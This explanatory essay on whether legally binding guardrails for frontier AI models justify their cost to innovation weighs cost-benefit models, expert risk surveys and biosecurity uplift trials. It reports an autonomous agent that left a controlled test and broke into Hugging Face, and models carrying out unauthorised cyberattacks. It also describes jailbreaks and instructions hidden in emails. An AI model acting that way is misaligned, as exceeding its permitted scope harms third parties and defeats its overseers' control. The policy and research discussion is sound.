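# Guardrails for frontier AI models: when the risks justify regulation even at a cost to innovation

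## Frontier models, guardrails and the dispute over regulating them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since about 2023, legislators, researchers and these companies have argued over whether to impose legally binding safety rules for these models, and how much delayed or abandoned innovation such rules would justify. In the United States, Congress has not yet passed a comprehensive law, and several states have begun to write their own.

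A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many different tasks and that firms can build into many products. Its developer is the company that trains it on a vast and varied body of text and computer code, usually by having it predict the next word or piece of a word. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) note in *Frontier AI Regulation* that the resulting abilities are broad and include translating, summarizing, answering questions and writing software. The firms that build products on a model and the people who use those products are not developers, and a rule may bind one of these groups but not the others.

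A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Anderljung and colleagues instead define it as a highly capable model that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Their definition is useful for drafting a rule, but it assumes much of what opponents of regulation deny, so it is better to define the term by capability and argue about the danger separately.

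A guardrail is a legal requirement for a model or its developer, such as testing before release or reporting an accident. Engineers and journalists often use the same word for the filters that make a chatbot refuse a request, but those are safeguards. A developer can remove a safeguard at any time unless a guardrail requires it to keep one.

### One model for the chemist and the poisoner

Researchers once took a drug-discovery system and set it to find the most toxic molecules it could. It produced over 40,000 candidates, as Anderljung and colleagues recount, some of them known chemical weapons and others new molecules that the system predicted would be at least as deadly. Whatever lets a program steer away from poison also lets it steer towards poison. (A list of predicted toxins is still some way from a weapon, since somebody has to make the stuff.)

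That system was narrow, and Anderljung and colleagues would leave narrow systems to other laws, because a system built to find poisons has an obvious purpose. A general-purpose model is harder to deal with, because a chemist working on an antidote and a poisoner may ask it the same question, and the developer can't know in advance who will ask. Almost any measure that blocks harmful uses therefore blocks some good ones too, so the trade-off between safety and innovation exists within a single product even without regulation.

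The risks are of two kinds. A person may misuse the model, for example to attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, or the model itself may take harmful action that neither its developer nor its user wanted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the developer Anthropic, ties misuse to the safeguards that a developer installs and tests. He ties the second risk, loss of control, to whether the developer trains the model carefully, can examine its inner workings well, and will hold it back when something looks wrong. Outsiders cannot misuse a model that a company keeps in its own laboratory unless they steal it. The model can still act harmfully there, so a rule that begins at public release comes too late for that kind of harm.

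### Three meanings of "threshold"

People on all sides of the dispute talk about thresholds, and they mean three different things.

Sometimes "threshold" means the point at which the expected harm is large enough to justify a binding rule despite its drawbacks. That point can't be measured directly because it depends on judgements about probabilities and values. Anderljung and colleagues admit that it is unclear where the line for "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities should fall.

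A coverage threshold is the figure in a law that determines who must obey it. Legislators want a figure that is easy to check, such as a company's revenue or the number of calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train its model, known as training compute. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues mentioned 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as a first filter, perhaps more than any model had needed at the time. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, uses the same number, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But compute is only a stand-in for danger, because better data or methods can produce an equally capable model with fewer calculations.

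A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger protections. An obvious candidate would be the ability to help an untrained person make a biological weapon.

The AI Kill Switch Act may not cover the kind of incident that preceded it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. The breach gave supporters of regulation a strong reason to think that binding rules were now worth having. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year from offering them to others. The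 breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released and that therefore had no customers. It also began inside one of the company's own tests, and the bill excludes incidents that occur within structured testing. The bill's sponsors could argue that the attack on Hugging Face took place outside the test even if it started within it, but the revenue requirement would remain an obstacle. A threshold based on hacking skill would have depended only on what the model could do, whether or not it was sold.

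### The argument of 2023 and what has happened since

Most earlier proposals would have regulated AI by where it was used, with one set of rules for the police and another for power stations. Anderljung and colleagues, twenty-four authors from universities, research institutes and developers, gave three reasons for thinking this approach would miss some of the gravest risks from frontier models.

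Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, had seemed to appear suddenly. Users also kept finding new abilities after release by rewording their requests or giving the model tools. Some researchers already doubted in 2023 that the sudden jumps were real, but the events of 2026 show that models can surprise developers even without them. OpenAI was deliberately testing its agent's skill at computer intrusion when the agent attacked a real company, so the problem was less the skill than where the agent used it. According to the 2023 paper, the models then in use did not appear to pose the kind of severe risks it warned about. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes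 frontier models that solve complex problems in many steps, write their developers' internal code and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

Deployed models are hard to make safe. Developers cannot specify exactly what a model should do in every situation, and users find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get round its refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant will read and follow. Nobody has solved these problems. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic was holding back the general release of new frontier models until it became better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Nat Purser, who directs US policy at a research institute that favours compulsory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

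Training a frontier model is very expensive but running one is cheap, so far more people can misuse such a model than could build it. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted the trained parameters on several websites. Imitation took longer. A freely available equivalent of AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, appeared about two years after the original. Amodei now estimates that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Both sides of the dispute over regulation can use these figures. If capabilities spread within a year, rules that begin only after release will often be too late. But a rule that binds only American companies will rarely gain more than six to twelve months before a Chinese developer has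 an equally capable model.

Anderljung and colleagues proposed a moderate response to these three problems: safety standards, reporting duties that let a regulator see what developers are doing, and enforcement, possibly including licences. They expected self-regulation to fall short but worried that regulation could stifle innovation. In a summary also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager wrote that building a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and inferred that rules would burden only a few rich companies. They also disclosed that some of the paper's authors worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and said it was healthy to be suspicious of this.

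### Who wants what in December 2026

After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will decide which bills Congress votes on. From January they will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). AP reported on 4 December that their leading proposals include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reporting. There is no consensus on which of these a final law should contain. A more restrictive proposal, from Representative Pramila Jayapal, would require every AI company to obtain a public charter modelled on those of national banks (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026).

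Democrats will also need Republican support. If President Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Some Republicans want a federal law. Jay Obernolte wrote the FRONTIER Act with the Democrat Lori Trahan, and Moran helps to lead a new cross-party caucus on AI safety. In the Senate, John Thune and Ted Cruz have worked with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill whose drafts would make companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms, according to unnamed sources in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill in September, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

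Much of the remaining dispute is over whether federal law should override state AI laws. Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act to preserve stricter state laws, but Obernolte has not yet agreed to her changes. The technology industry wants a single national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a 1 December panel at which Matt Schruers, the head of an industry association, argued that conflicting state rules burden small firms most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that a three-year freeze on state laws would be "a lifetime in AI".

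Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". According to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he also regards leadership in AI as a contest with China that the United States can win only with minimal regulation. AP adds that he sees the industry as driving the stock market. He does accept voluntary arrangements and has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". In September he signed an accord with the heads of six technology companies that provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety. But when Fiefia proposed a bill in Utah that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

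The heads of the leading developers have moved the other way, at least in what they say. In September Amodei called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. In an essay on 30 November, Amodei went further and asked Congress for compulsory risk assessments, independent testing backed by a government power to block unsafe models, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a powerful new model to help build its successor. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked the essay but did not believe it. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted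 was an industry draft that would override certain state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophe were imminent. The company's lobbying in 2027 will be better evidence of what it wants than the essay is.

Free-market critics distrust the regulator more than they distrust the developers. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objects that Amodei would give officials a kill switch over AI without explaining who would restrain those officials. He adds that regulating companies with armies of lawyers lets them write the rules and shut out later competitors. Exempting small firms does not fully answer him, because he is concerned about firms that hope to grow large enough to compete. Anderljung and his co-authors list regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer its own regulator, first among their open questions.

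Some people who think regulation is far too weak share that fear of capture. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can yet reliably determine a model's future dangers, so case-by-case approval would let companies continue dangerously with official endorsement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligence", AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and a pause in advanced development until federal rules exist. A new group called Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development and has launched a seven-figure campaign modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, believes a pause would give a slow Congress time to write a good law.

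Public opinion favours caution but is less clear about the remedy. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast", a view compatible with supporting anything from an audit requirement to a ban. An exit poll in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found that 56% of voters counted "AI and data centers" as a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That group would include voters angry about a local data centre's electricity use as well as those afraid of a rogue model.

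## Weighing expected harm against the cost of a rule

A large risk does not by itself justify a rule. Suppose a law made developers post a warning on their websites, and the warning changed nobody's behaviour. The law would waste money even if the chance of catastrophe were one in two. What counts is how much a rule reduces the risk, and the usual economic test compares that reduction with the price of achieving it. A rule passes if

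(fall in the probability of the harm) × (loss if the harm occurs) > (full cost of the rule).

The fall in probability is the probability of harm without the rule minus the probability with it. If developers already run a safety test, a law requiring that test reduces the risk only to the extent that they might otherwise have stopped running it.

Weighing expected harm against the cost of a rule requires measuring both in the same units, which means putting a dollar value on deaths. The economist Charles Jones points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) that American agencies routinely use $10 million or more per life. The figure is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

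The full cost of a rule includes auditors and paperwork, as well as the benefits lost when products arrive late or never. Economists count these losses even though no one is billed for them.

Multiplying probability by loss also treats a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion. People buy insurance even though it usually costs more than their expected loss, so the test probably gives too little weight to rare disasters.

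### The break-even point

The break-even risk reduction is the smallest fall in a catastrophe's probability that makes a rule worth its cost. It equals the rule's cost divided by the loss from the catastrophe. As an illustration, suppose a catastrophe caused with the help of AI killed 1.3 million people, as many as Covid-19 killed in the United States. At $10 million a life, the loss would be $13 trillion. A rule costing $1 billion a year would break even if it cut the yearly probability of this catastrophe by about 0.008 percentage points, or one chance in 13,000. If the rule also delayed useful products and its cost rose to $30 billion a year, it would have to cut the probability by about 0.23 points, or one chance in 430.

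| Harm (illustrative) | Loss | What a $1 billion rule must achieve each year | What a $30 billion rule must achieve each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe with 1.3 million deaths | $13 trillion | Cut the probability by 0.008 points | Cut the probability by 0.23 points |
| Cyberattack with $20 billion of damage | $20 billion | Cut the probability by 5 points | Prevent three attacks every two years |
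| Accident with 50 deaths | $0.5 billion | Prevent two accidents | Prevent 60 accidents |

Hardly anyone expects frontier models to cause sixty such accidents a year, let alone expects a law to prevent them all. The case for an expensive rule therefore depends almost entirely on the small chance of very large losses. Two people may agree about every AI accident so far and still disagree about a $30 billion rule, because only one of them thinks a model could help kill a million people. Smaller harms can justify a cheap rule. A reporting duty that cost $20 million a year, for example, would pay for itself if it prevented one 50-death accident every 25 years.

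### Are the probabilities just guesses?

One objection to weighing expected harm is that nobody knows the probabilities. The most quoted ones come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler et al., 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. Some of them estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

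AI Impacts ran its latest survey round in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. The median had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). An expected-loss calculation would normally use the mean, which is pulled up by a minority of very high answers. A quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more. The commentator Richard Hanania concludes from this spread, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field can't agree on anything.

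The sample may also be unrepresentative. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about one person in ten replied. It believes that researchers at frontier companies are under-represented because those companies now publish less at the conferences it used to build its list. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined an invitation to the 2023 round. He objected that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens it. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts replies that it randomly assigned three versions of the question and that all three produced medians of 5% or 10%. That is a fair answer to the concern about wording, but it doesn't address the possibility that people like Dietterich declined because they thought the risk was low.

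Wording certainly matters elsewhere in the survey. Researchers put an even chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was when every occupation could be automated, the date moved to 2098. People whose forecasts shift by 56 years with the phrasing probably can't tell a 5% chance of extinction from a 10% one. (The choice of people matters even more. At a public event at Harvard on the dangers of AI, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5% before anyone had spoken.)

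Individual experts' estimates are no firmer. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", in an interview quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) show how easily guesses can produce a credible-looking number. They split the route to doom into four uncertain steps: whether AI that can do all human work arrives, whether it takes over the main decisions, whether its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, and, if they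 don't, whether they later go wrong in a way nobody can correct. Giving each step a 50% chance produces a 19% chance of doom.

These probabilities are guesses, but a rough one is enough for the break-even calculation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts about a disaster that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI advances rapidly up to 2030, the median expert gives a 10% chance that AI causes such a disaster by 2100. Spread evenly over 75 years, this is about 0.14% a year. If 10% of Americans died, the loss would be about 34 million people, or $340 trillion at $10 million each. The $30 billion rule would then break even by removing about a sixteenth of the yearly risk. If the true risk were ten times smaller, the rule would have to remove more than 60% of it. If it were twenty times smaller, the rule would cost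 more than it saved even if it removed all of the risk.

Two people whose estimates of the danger differ tenfold can therefore both have grounds to support the same law, provided that it works well. An opponent has to argue either that the risk is far below the median estimate or that the law would barely reduce it. The second argument is harder to answer, because these surveys collect estimates of how likely disaster is, not of how much a given law would change the odds. Some of the lower estimates may assume that governments will act, as a reader commenting on Hanania's post observed. If a forecaster gives a low estimate because they expect strict laws, that estimate isn't evidence against such laws.

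In a more recent survey of researchers that Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That preference does not show how much innovation they would give up to do so.

### How much safety is worth buying

Jones starts from the pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output to limit a disease with a mortality of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. (He concedes that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.) To find a better figure he derives a formula for *s*, the share of national income worth spending to reduce the risk of extinction:

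*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious value, so 1% more spending removes 0.01% of the risk. He assumes a 1% risk over two decades, far below the survey averages. The value of life is $10 million divided by the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year, or about 180. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% by 180 gives the share of GDP worth spending, which is at least about 1.8%. He places no value on future generations in this calculation.

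Jones then builds a fuller model, in which the effectiveness of spending depends on the amount spent. People spend money to reduce the risk of extinction for ten years and then face that risk once. The risk would be 1% without any spending. Spending can remove at most half of it, and a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. Under these baseline assumptions, Jones finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the starting risk is only 0.5%, the best spending level is 8.3% of GDP a year.

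The best amount to spend is zero if the starting risk is 0.1%, or if spending is five times less effective than in the baseline. Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly drawn inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs.

These percentages look too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years uses up nearly 1.6 years of output and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values the life an average person has left after those ten years at about 120 years' consumption, so the reduction is worth about 0.4 of a year's output, a quarter of what it cost. His equation appears to set the lives saved against one year of lost consumption instead of ten. With all ten years counted, the first dollar of safety spending returns about 42 cents, and the best amount to spend at a 1% risk is zero. The 1.8% from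 the short formula likewise becomes a total for the whole period instead of a yearly figure.

Spending becomes worthwhile again if the risk exceeds about 2.4%, or if people today care about even one future generation, an assumption that triples the value of survival in one of Jones's variations. A modest chance of everyone dying can still justify large sacrifices, as he argues. But his claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is right in most cases requires a higher risk, or more effective spending, than his baseline assumes.

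Jones's claim is also about spending on safety, not regulation. He ends by asking which policies would help, and raises the possibility of a tax on AI chips to fund safety research. The effectiveness of a law may be far higher or lower than his 0.01. Stopping one reckless release might cost a single company a few months' sales and remove a good part of a year's risk, while requiring long reports that nobody reads would cost money without reducing risk. In Jones's baseline, spending $30 billion, roughly a thousandth of American GDP, removes less than a thousandth of the risk that money can remove. Supporters of regulation have to believe that a well-chosen rule does much better, which is plausible if developers are still neglecting cheap precautions.

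### Growth, cures and the risk worth taking

The 2025 paper assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), Jones asks whether to use such AI at all if it might either enrich everyone or kill everyone.

Suppose that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of human extinction. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI therefore adds 10% of consumption against an expected loss of 6% (1% × 6), so it is worth continuing. As people grow richer, their lives become more valuable to them, and they should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss is already 12%, so they should never begin. Jones says he made these risks up.

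How soon society should stop running the AI depends on risk aversion, which in these models measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If risk aversion is 1, doubling someone's income halves the value of another dollar to them, and society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in incomes. If it is 2, doubling income cuts the value of another dollar to a quarter, and society should stop after four and a half years, accepting a 4% chance of extinction for a 57% rise in consumption. Many economists consider the second value more realistic.

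In a second version, the risk comes all at once, when society adopts the AI. With a risk aversion of 2, adoption is worthwhile if the chance of extinction is below 4.9%, and with a risk aversion of 3 the limit falls to 1.9%. Even if the AI made people infinitely rich, these limits would rise only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because there is a limit to how much happiness money can add.

If AI also cures enough disease to halve the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk jumps to 29.0% with risk aversion of 2 and 26.5% with risk aversion of 3. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra dollars do, and Jones points out that lives saved from disease are "in the same units" as lives risked in a catastrophe. Caring more about future generations doesn't necessarily favour caution, because they would live longer too. When Jones gives the future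 much more weight, in a version where AI also brings unlimited wealth, the acceptable risk rises above 90%.

The best objection to regulation is that it can delay cures, since deaths caused by a delay matter as much as deaths in a catastrophe. The cost-benefit test can count these deaths. If a rule delays by a year a treatment that would have saved 3,000 people in that time, those deaths alone add $30 billion to the rule's cost, at $10 million per death.

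But Jones's 29% comes from comparing the use of a dangerous AI with never using one. It is relevant to a permanent ban like the one Sanders and Casar propose for superintelligence, and much less so to a rule that delays AI. In his example AI saves 0.5% of the population each year, so a year's delay loses as many lives, on average, as an extra half a percentage point of extinction risk. A 90-day wait, the longest that Amodei suggests before a new model helps to build its successor, would be equivalent to about an eighth of a point if it delayed every cure by the full 90 days. A rule that delays AI should therefore reduce extinction risk by enough to make up for the lives lost to the delay, and a good one might if AI is anywhere near as dangerous as the surveys suggest. An audit that a developer can finish while preparing a release needn't delay any cure. Jones notes that he leaves out the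 option of waiting until the AI is safer.

Some of the cures may also come from narrow systems that predict protein shapes or screen drugs, which most proposals for frontier models would not restrict. And halving the death rate is a very optimistic assumption. Without it, the limits return to a few per cent, below the median answer in the latest AI Impacts survey.

Growiec and Prettner reach a far more cautious result. They imagine a planner who wants the best for humanity and must decide whether to build an AI that would take over the economy and raise growth to 30% a year. With risk aversion of 1.5, the planner accepts at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. Jones's equation gives a limit of about 14%, about fifty times higher, with the same risk aversion and growth and no cures.

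Most of the gap comes from the value of being alive implicit in each paper. Jones chooses his to match the $10 million that agencies use. Growiec and Prettner start from a bare subsistence level, at which life is worth nothing, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that amount. This makes a year of life worth more than 400 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's paper. Anyone who accepts the agencies' figure should therefore give little weight to the 0.28%. Growiec and Prettner warn readers to treat such results with caution, because economists have hardly begun to study how humanity as a whole weighs the risk of extinction.

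With risk aversion of 1, the implied value of life is much closer to the usual one, and their planner would accept a 45% risk for such growth. But if people could pay to remove the danger, the same planner would permanently give up 87.5% of consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds, because an economy growing at 30% a year would make up the loss in about seven years. The two results are compatible because a risk can be worth taking and still be worth reducing, and regulators are usually deciding whether to reduce it.

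All these models average over people who would accept different levels of risk. Jones observes that the poor have more to gain from growth and may reasonably accept more risk than the rich. Growiec and Prettner add that a few company heads and political leaders will probably make the decision, and that these people seem unusually willing to take risks. A developer that proceeds because it would accept a 20% risk for itself also imposes that risk on everyone else.

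### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The test seems to justify any rule if the possible loss is large enough. If we count the trillions of people who might live in the future, a one-in-a-million chance of saving them is worth millions of lives, which outweighs almost any cost. A regulator who reasoned this way could ban anything by describing a terrible enough disaster.

The example with 1.3 million deaths counts only Americans now alive, so it doesn't depend on this trick. To justify its cost, the $1 billion rule has to reduce the yearly chance of the disaster by 1 in 13,000. That is somewhat smaller than an American's yearly chance of dying in a road accident, a risk that governments already regulate. A rule can also fail the test. In Jones's model, a 0.1% risk of extinction was too low to justify any spending.

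The objection has more force when the harm is extinction. The lives of 340 million Americans are valued at $3.4 quadrillion, so a $1 billion rule would break even if it cut the yearly probability of extinction by one in 3.4 million. No one can estimate an effect that small or even be sure of its direction, since a rule that slows careful developers might let a careless one get ahead and raise the danger by just as much. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the threat of extinction from AI, even though its probability is unknown. But that duty doesn't determine which rules would reduce the threat. Supporters of a particular rule still need to explain how it would prevent a disaster and show that the likely reduction in risk outweighs the ways the rule could backfire.

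## What the evidence shows about dangerous capabilities and misuse

A rule for AI models can remove only the danger that the models add. If a poisoner could find the same recipe in a library, a chatbot's refusal to provide it doesn't prevent the poisoning. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this added danger marginal risk, meaning the risk from misuse of a model beyond what was already possible with older technology, such as web search, or with other models. The paper is about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, but the idea applies to any model.

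Kapoor and colleagues judge marginal risk in six steps. An analyst names the attacker and the kind of attack, describes the existing risk without the model, describes the existing defences, shows what risk the model adds, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states what remains uncertain. The researchers checked seven earlier studies, on dangers from phishing to biological weapons, and found six incomplete. The six were not necessarily wrong, but on their own they could not show that the models had made anyone less safe. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what was already available.

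The comparison doesn't always favour the developers. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open-weight models let amateurs make images that had once taken some skill with Photoshop, and nobody could recall the models. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. The evidence on hacking has changed a good deal since then.

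### From ability to harm

Misuse of a model causes harm only if four conditions are met. The model must have a dangerous capability. Someone with bad intentions must be able to use that capability despite the developer's safeguards. The model must give that person uplift, meaning that they do better at the harmful task than they would without the model. Finally, the person's attempt must succeed, and it can fail if police intervene in time or the weapon doesn't work.

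Researchers can measure uplift by giving some people a model and others only the internet, then comparing how often each group succeeds. A model's ability is much easier to test, since that takes only a set of questions and a computer. Most of the published evidence is therefore about ability, and a high score on such a test is weak evidence that the model would help someone cause harm.

Building a biological weapon also requires many steps to succeed in sequence. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera calculates that if each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is less than 1%. She argues that AI helps substantially with research and planning, but most of the later steps are physical and require hands-on skill, so the overall odds remain extremely low.

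By her arithmetic, an attacker could also benefit from small improvements at every step. If a model raised the chance of success at each of the seven steps from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing all seven would more than triple, from 0.8% to 2.8%. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether a model helps only with planning or also in the laboratory.

### Novices in the laboratory

AI models overtook experts on written tests some time ago. SecureBio, a non-profit, wrote 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Leading virologists averaged 22% on the portions they took, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%. Novices who could consult a model scored 28%, which was higher than the virologists' average but only about half what the models scored alone.

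*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that, across eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with a model were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. About nine in ten participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. These findings are evidence of ability, access to information and uplift on computer-based tasks.

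By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, one researcher recalls in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. It was still unclear whether a beginner could use such knowledge to do laboratory work. That summer, the researcher helped to run a trial with the non-profit Active Site to find out.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the results. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. A random draw gave 77 of them the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and gave the other 76 only the internet. Over eight weeks the participants worked alone on tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a virus used in gene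 therapy in place of a dangerous one. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model. (The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped to fund the trial but had no authority over its design.)

Four people with models completed the three core tasks, or 5.2%, against five people without them, or 6.6%.

Four successes against five are too few to prove that the models were useless. The 95% confidence interval for the models' effect runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. Because the tasks were much harder than expected, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

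The other measures mostly favoured the models. In the model group, 68.8% of participants kept cells alive and growing, against 55.3% in the internet group, and they did it about six days sooner. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that a model multiplies a novice's success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the main result. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

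Even a modest effect can matter to a regulator. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a biological attack killing 1.3 million Americans were 1 in 1,000 without AI, and that models multiplied it by 1.4. The models would add a 1 in 2,500 chance each year, about five times the reduction at which a rule costing $1 billion a year breaks even. If the chance without AI were 1 in 100,000, the models would add so little risk that the same rule could not pay for itself even if it worked perfectly. The trial measured how much models help with laboratory tasks, but nobody has measured the underlying risk that this help would multiply.

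Successful biological attacks have been very rare, and in February 2026 Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reported that none had used AI. One explanation is that the few people who want to commit mass murder seldom have the necessary expertise. This is also why specialists worry about AI that could supply that expertise.

The trial may overstate or understate today's danger. The developers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests, so the trial did not test whether users could get such answers with the filters on. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain the materials themselves. On the other hand, they used models from mid-2025, and some used them clumsily. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

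Whether newer models would help novices more depends on why the novices in the trial failed. If they lacked manual skill, a more capable chatbot would not help much. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, which is consistent with this explanation. But SecureBio and RAND, a research organisation, later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Developers can correct bad advice much more easily than they can teach manual skills, so the trial's null result is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026 than about those of 2025.

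Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. The developer Reflection says in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it is in the early stages of running such trials. Before releasing Beam, it ran a small exercise on paper in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. The difference between the models was not statistically significant, and one participant's result was an outlier. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift.

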